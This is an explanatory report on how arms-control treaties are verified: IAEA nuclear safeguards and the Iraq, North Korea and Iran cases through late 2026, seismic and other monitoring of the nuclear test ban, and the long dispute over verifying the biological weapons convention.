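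The IAEA was founded in July 1957 to promote nuclear technology and to make sure that its help served no military purpose. Its uranium bank handled little material because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal with customers directly, but suppliers often made safeguards a condition of sale. The agency's first safeguards document, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. A broader system followed in 1965, and the agency extended it to plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel in 1966 and to fuel factories in 1968. These rules applied only to particular items, so a country could put an imported reactor under safeguards and run one it had built itself without inspection.

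France tested a bomb in 1960 and China did in 1964. President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that a treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw a gain in preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was especially anxious to prevent a West German bomb.

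The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their right to civil nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

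Critics have called this arrangement unequal since the treaty began. Five states may keep their arsenals, their duty to disarm has no deadline, and the treaty doesn't require them to admit inspectors. India refused to join for these reasons, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Israel and Pakistan also stayed out. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would raise their costs and learn their industrial secrets. To share the burden, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to place their own civil plants under safeguards.

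Nearly 190 states have joined anyway, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and this is probably a bigger reason to stay in the treaty than access to reactor technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, and South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991. It is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, because American alliances and the cost of a bomb programme also discouraged governments from building weapons.

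In 1971 the IAEA's board approved a model for the agreements that the NPT requires. These comprehensive safeguards cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. They are meant to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of material in time for others to react. To satisfy the industrial countries, however, the negotiators limited routine inspections to agreed points in plants that the state had declared.

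### From declaration to conclusion

When a country has a factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium, its government first sends the IAEA the plant's design and a list of the material in it, then reports every receipt and shipment. The operator and the IAEA divide the plant into accounting areas and agree on where to measure material crossing the boundaries. Because the state being checked also keeps the records, the inspectors have to test them independently.

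Inspectors first compare the plant's records with the government's reports. Then they count containers, weigh some, and use radiation detectors to confirm what is inside. They send small samples to a laboratory near Vienna for more exact analysis.

Inspectors seldom measure everything, because a random sample can be enough. Suppose a store holds 100 identical cans with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each, so that a state would have to empty five of them to get 8 kg. If inspectors measure 45 cans chosen at random, the chance that they miss all five empty ones is

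(55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.046

or a little under 5 percent, provided their instruments can recognise an empty can.

Inspectors seal containers and leave cameras running when they leave a site. The seals show at the next visit whether anyone has opened a container, though they can't prevent it. If the seals and recordings are intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurements. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge, and if it is lost, inspectors must measure the material again.

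At least once a year the operator takes stock and the inspectors check the material balance:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the plant began with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg, shipped 45 kg and has 103 kg left, then

100 + 50 − 45 − 103 = 2 kg

is unaccounted for. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer needs far less plutonium and that the agency should cut the figure to about 1 kg.

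A gap of 2 kg can arise without theft, because plutonium powder settles in pipes and filters and every scale has some error. If the combined measurement error is typically 3 kg, that gap is unremarkable, but if the error is typically 0.5 kg, the inspectors will want an explanation. Each year the agency combines these results with other evidence to reach a conclusion about each state. Its director general reports serious failures to a board of 35 governments, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

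### Where the bookkeeping breaks down

Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent reactor fuel. A measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. A state could remove enough plutonium for several bombs, and the loss would look like ordinary measurement error.

The threshold for a reliable alarm is even higher. For an alarm to catch a theft 95 percent of the time, with false alarms only 5 percent of the time, the missing amount must be about 3.3 times the standard error. At this plant that is over 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. If the plant takes stock every month, only about 670 kg passes through between counts, so the standard error drops to 6.7 kg and the detectable loss to about 22 kg. That is still almost three significant quantities, and a government could take less than that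 every month. To detect the loss of 8 kg from the annual balance, the plant would need to cut its error to about 0.03 percent, less than a thirtieth of what it is now.

Something similar happened at Japan's smaller plant at Tokai. In 2003 the government disclosed that over 25 years the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the fuel was calculated to contain. After officials allowed for plutonium lost in waste and for radioactive decay, the gap was still 59 kg. The IAEA found no sign of diversion, but it could not have ruled it out from the accounts alone. At plants of this size the IAEA therefore depends heavily on cameras, instruments in the pipework and inspectors who are present whenever the plant runs.

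### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and placed its declared nuclear material under safeguards. In November 1990, three months after the invasion of Kuwait, IAEA inspectors checked Iraq's reactor fuel and found all of it in place.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and gave inspectors the right to search almost anywhere. They found a large secret bomb programme. Iraq had built calutrons, which use giant magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Y-12 had used them in 1945, and most experts considered them obsolete. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed a convoy carrying the equipment away. Iraq had also worked on centrifuges and on the design of a weapon. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year, but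 in buildings that Iraq had not declared and the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

The accounts had been correct for the material they covered. The inspectors missed the rest because they had been told to confirm what Iraq had declared and had very little means of checking for anything it had left out. The 1946 consultants had warned that inspectors can't search intelligently for a process they have never heard of. Iraq showed that inspectors can also miss a well-known process if they aren't allowed into nearby buildings.

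The IAEA's board responded in 1992 by affirming that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. In May 1997 it approved the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state may choose to accept. A state with a protocol must describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to the workshops that make centrifuge parts, along with relevant research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building. They can also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect dust too fine to see, which can reveal that someone nearby has enriched uranium.

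More than 140 states now have an Additional Protocol in force. For these states, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. For states with only the older agreement, it can conclude this only about the material they declared. The protocol doesn't give inspectors the right to search a country at will, so finding a hidden plant usually depends on a tip, a satellite picture or a discrepancy in trade records. Acceptance is also voluntary, so a government that wants to hide nuclear activities can decline the protocol.

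### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, once, in 1990. The IAEA could test this claim because some plutonium slowly decays into americium, and the amount that has built up since separation shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several rounds of separation, so North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared.

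In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council. A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared itself out of the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, which seismic stations around the world recorded. The Security Council imposed sanctions and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea has carried out five more tests.

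Inspectors returned for a time but have had no access since 2009, so the IAEA now monitors North Korea mainly by satellite. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board in November 2026 that North Korea had built another extension to its enrichment plant at Yongbyon in about six weeks, according to AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026). ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN nuclear watchdog says* (2026) reports that Kim Jong Un has said he could return to talks if the United States respects North Korea's status as a nuclear state. Safeguards had exposed the false declaration within months, but only governments could stop the programme, and China in particular did not want to push North Korea to the point of collapse.

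### Iran, up to late 2026

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, and inspectors later established that Iran had hidden nuclear work for about 18 years. Wipe samples from Natanz contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran blamed second-hand equipment from Pakistan, and the IAEA's analysis largely supported this. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and sent the case to the Security Council, which began imposing sanctions in December 2006.

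Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and its stock of uranium, applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor its plants continuously. In exchange, the other parties lifted most sanctions. The agreement also kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto, which Baruch had tried to abolish, to block the return of UN sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

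The United States left the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in, striking three nuclear sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect in September over the objections of Russia and China. The sanctions mechanism worked as designed but did not restore the inspections.

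According to the IAEA, before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. This stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that inspectors should check such material every month but have been unable to verify it since June 2025. The agency also doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, because the war began on the day its inspectors were due to visit.

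Inspectors' access in Iran has narrowed since November 2025, when Grossi told the IAEA's board that they had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, inspectors visited only the power station at Bushehr, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

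Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling, and Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions permit, but not while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear sites. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim.

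After two rounds of bombing, Iran understandably fears that information given to inspectors could help its enemies choose targets. But the uranium stock was already close to weapons grade before the bombing began, and every month without an inspection makes it harder to establish where it went. Even if the inspectors return, some of the uranium may be under rubble, in which case the accounts could not show whether a gap in the material balance meant that Iran had moved the material or that the bombing had scattered it.

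Iranian MPs were debating whether to leave the NPT in November 2026, as Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). Article X of the treaty allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal, and the Security Council took no action when it did.

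## The nuclear test ban

A ban on nuclear tests looked easier to check than a ban on making bomb material. A country can hide a centrifuge plant by keeping IAEA inspectors out, but a nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, air or water that instruments in other countries can record. In 1958, before their governments had begun to negotiate a treaty, scientists from both sides of the Cold War tried to work out how to check a test ban. Governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in 1963, and in 1996 they adopted a ban on all nuclear explosions, which has still not entered into force.

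### The Geneva experts, 1958

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a large series of tests and announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts, calling such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets assumed a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the experts would determine whether a treaty was feasible.

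The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. The United States, Britain, France and Canada sent a joint team, and the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent separate ones. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, but the US State Department sent only three junior observers.

The experts soon agreed that sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris would reveal most explosions in the air, and that underwater sound would reveal those in the oceans. A deep underground explosion might produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, which the United States carried out in Nevada in 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equal to 1,700 tonnes of TNT. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size.

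The experts distinguished explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down. The network needed enough stations for at least five to record this movement clearly.

American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90 percent of events down to one kiloton. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts and wanted to use existing earthquake stations as well. Western experts objected that a country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires. Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which both sides accepted. This network would identify 90 percent of events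 only at five kilotons and above. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain unexplained, and inspectors would have to visit the sites.

The Soviet Union agreed to 15 to 20 posts on its territory, each with 30 or more staff, and to foreign observers on its air-sampling flights. Many in the American delegation had suspected that the Soviets wanted a weak system so that they could test in secret. Scoville reported in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, that every Western delegate he asked about this had changed his mind. But the experts did not settle who could order an inspection. Western governments wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

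### Bigger doubts, and a big hole

In January 1959 the American negotiators told Tsarapkin that new underground tests in Nevada, the Hardtack II series, had made the Geneva network look much weaker, and that it would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for five-kiloton explosions, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number for those two countries was about zero.

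Officials knew at the time that the estimates were uncertain. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records a warning from James Fisk, who had led the American experts, that further tests might change the calculations again.

Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, then worked out that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a large underground cavity. He estimated that this "decoupling" could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A US government panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. The Soviets were outraged, and asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to break it. The method was hard to carry out. By 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million preparing to build a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, but had not begun construction.

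In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more. The Soviet Union was willing to accept this limit if both sides also paused smaller tests. American experts converted magnitude into yield with the formula

magnitude = 3.9 + ⅔ × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

which gives about 19 kilotons at the limit. But the rock at a test site affects how strongly the waves travel. For the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, seismologists later found

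magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

and there the same limit corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. In Nevada it turned out to be about 10. The two governments were therefore close to accepting a rule that would have restricted Soviet tests four times as tightly as American ones, and neither knew it.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

The negotiators argued for much of the next three years over how many inspections to allow. The United States first asked for about 20 a year on Soviet territory and came down to eight to ten, while the Soviets offered two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, believed that an American diplomat had hinted at two to four. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, released in January 1963, Kennedy replied that the only figure the diplomat had mentioned was eight to ten. Khrushchev answered that inspections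 were unnecessary and that he had offered them only to reach an agreement.

Talks on unmanned seismic stations stalled too. The United States thought seven in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a comprehensive ban, even if he and Khrushchev agreed on a number.

Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Negotiators in Moscow then finished a treaty of five short articles in less than two weeks in July 1963. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it. The treaty provides for no joint verification, so each government relied on its own instruments.

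The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed the development of weapons. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made their support conditional on an extensive programme of underground tests. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

These explosions gave seismologists plenty of data. In the early 1960s they had noticed that explosions create much weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong deep waves. In Nevada the average difference was more than sixfold. Comparing the two kinds of waves was a far better way to tell explosions from earthquakes than using the direction of the first movement, which is often impossible to read. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

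### Three trials of a network

According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976. The group, which Sweden had proposed, brought together government scientists from East, West and neutral countries to design a way to exchange seismic data. They did not have to decide whether a particular event was a nuclear test or whether governments should ban tests, which probably helped the group survive the worst years of the Cold War.

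Thirty-seven countries took part in the first trial, in late 1984. They exchanged basic measurements, such as the arrival times and strengths of seismic waves, over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services. The exchange worked, but some messages went missing. Analysts also had trouble matching signals to events, because they could not check the original recordings. In 1986 the Soviet Union, which had long been wary of sharing such recordings, proposed exchanging them.

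The second trial ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and involved 34 countries. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts wanted to find out whether it could quickly collect full recordings, process them and return the results. Four experimental centres, in Washington, Moscow, Stockholm and Canberra, shared the work. The trial showed that the exchange was possible, but reconciling the centres' results took too much time and labour. The group therefore decided to use a single centre and have the main stations send data straight to it.

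They tested this design at full scale from 1 January 1995, with a centre near Washington. Sixty countries took part, according to the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996). The main stations transmitted continuously and detected events, and the centre requested recordings from a larger set of auxiliary stations when it needed more detail. The trial was still running when diplomats finished the treaty, which adopted this two-level design.

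### The 1996 treaty and the 44 states

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) began in January 1994. Their Mexican chairman, Miguel Marín Bosch, tried to finish before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in spring 1995, but the nuclear powers prevented it, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996). France and China still wanted to test. France last tested in January 1996 and China in July 1996, according to *Frequently asked questions* by the CTBTO, the organisation that runs the monitoring system. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992.

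The treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. All 44 took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia in particular did not want to be bound while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. A list based on reactors included those last three without singling them out. India objected to the pressure to ratify and to the lack of a timetable for disarmament, and blocked consensus in Geneva. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. India and Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998.

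The treaty still lacks ratification from nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its ageing warheads.

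Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin said this put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russia remains a signatory, and its monitoring stations still send data. Under the entry-into-force clause, any one of the nine can keep the treaty from taking effect. With a lower threshold, like the one in the Montreal Protocol, the CTBT would have entered into force long ago, but without some of the states most likely to test.

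### The monitoring system and North Korea

The treaty provides for 337 facilities (321 stations and 16 laboratories) that use four technologies. The CTBTO's preparatory commission has been building and running them since 1997, even though the treaty is not in force. The CTBTO says it had about 80 stations in 2005, and it now has around 300 facilities.

| Technology | Planned facilities | What it detects |
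|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 stations | Waves in the ground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 stations | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 stations | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Radionuclide | 80 stations, 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases |

A data centre in Vienna combines the signals and sends the results to member states, which judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. Seismic stations can locate an underground explosion within hours but cannot prove that it was nuclear. Radioactive xenon can provide that proof if enough of it leaks from the rock and the wind carries it to a station.

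The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

| Test | Seismic magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Under 1 |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 2–5 |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 6–16 |
| January 2016 | 4.8 | 7–15 |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | 15–25 |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | 140–250 |

North Korea's first nuclear test was a good trial of the monitoring network because the bomb was small and the network was little more than half built. Twenty-two seismic stations still recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station in northern Canada detected xenon that matched a release from North Korea. In 2013, a Japanese station detected xenon 55 days after another North Korean test. The network did not conclusively link radioactive gas to any of the country's other four tests.

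The yields are much less certain than the detections. For a magnitude of 4.1, the formula for Kazakhstan gives a yield of 0.3 kilotons, while a later one for Nevada gives 1.7. Outsiders do not know exactly how deep North Korea buried its bombs, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Did the scientists make the treaty possible?

The negotiators of 1994 started with a seismic network that was nearly ready, and they modelled the other three monitoring networks on it. Ringdal (1996), a Norwegian seismologist, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most advanced of the four largely because of the Group of Scientific Experts. Without the group, diplomats would probably have needed more time, and they had little to spare, since India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons within two years of the treaty's adoption.

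Monitoring was good enough for a comprehensive ban by the late 1960s, but governments did not agree on one until after the Cold War, which suggests that poor monitoring was not the main obstacle. France and China signed only after completing their last tests. Better instruments also did not settle the argument about cheating, which moved to smaller explosions. In 1958 experts argued about explosions of five kilotons, and by 1999 senators were worried about explosions of less than one. Because the treaty bans even the smallest nuclear explosion, opponents can always point to one that the network might miss. Scientists made it possible for willing governments to check a treaty, but they had nothing comparable to offer governments that wanted to keep the option of testing.

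### Threats to resume testing

On 29 October 2025 President Trump said he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests the weapons. Officials' later statements left unclear whether he meant explosions or missile launches. A week later Putin said Russia would keep its obligations under the CTBT but would respond if the United States or another party tested, according to the Russian state media report *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям* (Zakharova, 2026).

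Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). Early in 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The CTBTO said its network had recorded two tiny seismic events, twelve seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can reliably detect a nuclear test, so the CTBTO could not tell what had caused them.

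American researchers have since set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a decoupled nuclear test and learn how to recognise one, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026). Under the CTBT, inspectors could search a suspected site if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed, and no country would have a veto. But they cannot do so until the treaty enters into force.

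No state was openly violating the ban in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The association's director, Daryl Kimball, wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites in the meantime. The association and other groups suggested such checks in 2005, but some governments dismissed the idea as premature at the time.

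## Biological and chemical weapons

Seismologists can record a nuclear explosion from another continent, but no instrument can identify a laboratory growing anthrax or a factory making nerve gas from that distance. Checking a ban on biological or chemical weapons usually means going inside the building. Governments banned biological weapons in 1972 without providing for inspectors. The chemical weapons ban, signed in 1993, set up an agency that employs inspectors and uses tonnage thresholds to determine which plants they may visit.

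The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of biological and chemical weapons in war, though states could still make and store them. Disarmament negotiators kept treating the two together until 1968, when Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first. Most generals considered germs slow and unreliable, while the superpowers had large chemical stockpiles and meant to keep them. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed, whatever other countries did. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint treaty in March 1971, and negotiators had a treaty text about six months later.

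### A ban that relies on complaints

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine company or an army laboratory that tests masks may therefore keep anthrax, but the treaty does not specify how much.

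According to the UN disarmament office's summary in *Biological Weapons Convention*, a party that suspects another of violating the treaty can consult it or, under Article VI, ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Any permanent member can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct. The United States could accept this because it had already given up biological weapons and benefited when any other country did the same.

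The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, expanded its own biological weapons programme while the treaty was taking effect. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine enterprise founded in the early 1970s, became the centre of a secret network that employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980 but never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues reached the city in 1992 and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, downwind of a military laboratory, and farm animals had died farther along the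 same line. The team estimated in 1994 that the laboratory had released between a few milligrams and about a gram of spores.

Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed. Since 1987 the parties have exchanged yearly reports on their laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease, but the Soviet reports left out the weapons work. About half of the parties still send no report in a typical year.

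### VEREX and the draft protocol

In September 1991 the parties asked a group of government experts to examine possible ways to verify the treaty "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 under Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat. Its members, like the seismologists in Geneva in 1958, were to say what was technically possible and leave the choice to governments.

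The experts identified 21 measures. Some could work from a distance, such as compulsory declarations, satellite images and monitoring of scientific publications. Others required a visit: interviews, audits of records, samples, medical examinations of staff, or instruments left running in a plant. For each measure, the experts asked how much it would reveal, whether it could distinguish a banned activity from a permitted one, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets.

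No measure was sufficient on its own. A sample containing anthrax proves little at a vaccine plant, where inspectors would expect to find it. But if the plant has declared only one small vaccine line and its records show far more fermentation than that line needs, the same sample is much more suspicious. The experts concluded that some of the measures, used in combination, would strengthen the treaty, but they did not promise that any combination would catch a careful violator.

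On that basis, a special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a binding protocol. By 2001 its working text had grown to 343 pages, much of it in square brackets to mark disagreement. Tóth, who chaired this group too, replaced that text with a 218-page compromise. Under the compromise, states would declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories, vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous organisms. A new agency would visit declared sites chosen partly at random, and parties could request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or building.

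*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states spoke in favour of using Tóth's text as the basis for a decision. Then, on 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the group that his government could not support the text "even with changes". The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would not endorse further negotiations either.

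Mahley's main argument in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that there were too many relevant facilities to monitor effectively. The United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Negotiators of the chemical treaty could ask states to declare the plants that made key ingredients, because these were few and needed recognisable equipment, but almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be converted to weapons work. States would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 200 and received five visits a year, a weapons maker that left the choice to chance would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit to its site each year. In practice, it would use a site that it did not have to declare.

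He also wanted to protect secrets. The United States had the largest biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and a list of its projects could show an enemy which defences were weak. Companies feared that a visitor could infer a market's size from a plant's capacity, or copy an efficient layout. Some delegations wanted Western suppliers to abolish their export controls as part of the deal, which the United States refused to consider.

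The three British scholars replied that no treaty could make a government confess to a secret weapons programme. They argued that declarations would give others something to check, and that questions about gaps and oddities would make cheating riskier. They also pointed out that the United States had accused several parties of violations without using the treaty's consultation procedure, which Cuba had used in 1997 for a complaint against the United States. According to the record published with Mahley (2001), *The Biological Weapons Convention*, James Leonard, a former ambassador, had told Congress that month that finishing the protocol, despite its flaws, would make the United States safer.

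Mahley was right that random visits would probably miss a hidden laboratory. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American officials had secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada, with equipment bought on the open market, to see whether anyone would notice. But the same report gave critics reason to think that the United States had projects to protect. Mahley also conceded that the biodefence provisions included several things his government had demanded, so some of the gaps he complained about were there to satisfy the United States. His case against routine visits was much stronger than his case against a standing agency that could investigate an outbreak like the one at Sverdlovsk.

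That December the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. For the next two decades they met mainly to exchange information.

### The talks that opened in 2022

Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, a claim that Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, traces to a decade-old disinformation campaign. A consultative meeting in September 2022 reached no consensus on the allegations (Arms Control Law, *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, 2022). In October Russia became the first state to use Article VI, the BWC's only formal route to an investigation. In November it asked the Security Council for an investigation and got two votes in favour, its own and China's, with three against and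 ten abstentions. The process established nothing about the allegations, although most governments already thought them baseless.

A month later the parties agreed to create a working group on strengthening the convention, putting verification on the agenda for the first time since 2001. The United States "strongly supported" the group, according to an American working paper published by the United Nations. The group decides by consensus. Its last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and it reports to a review conference in 2027.

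By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These agreements are provisional, so any state can abandon them if the whole text fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

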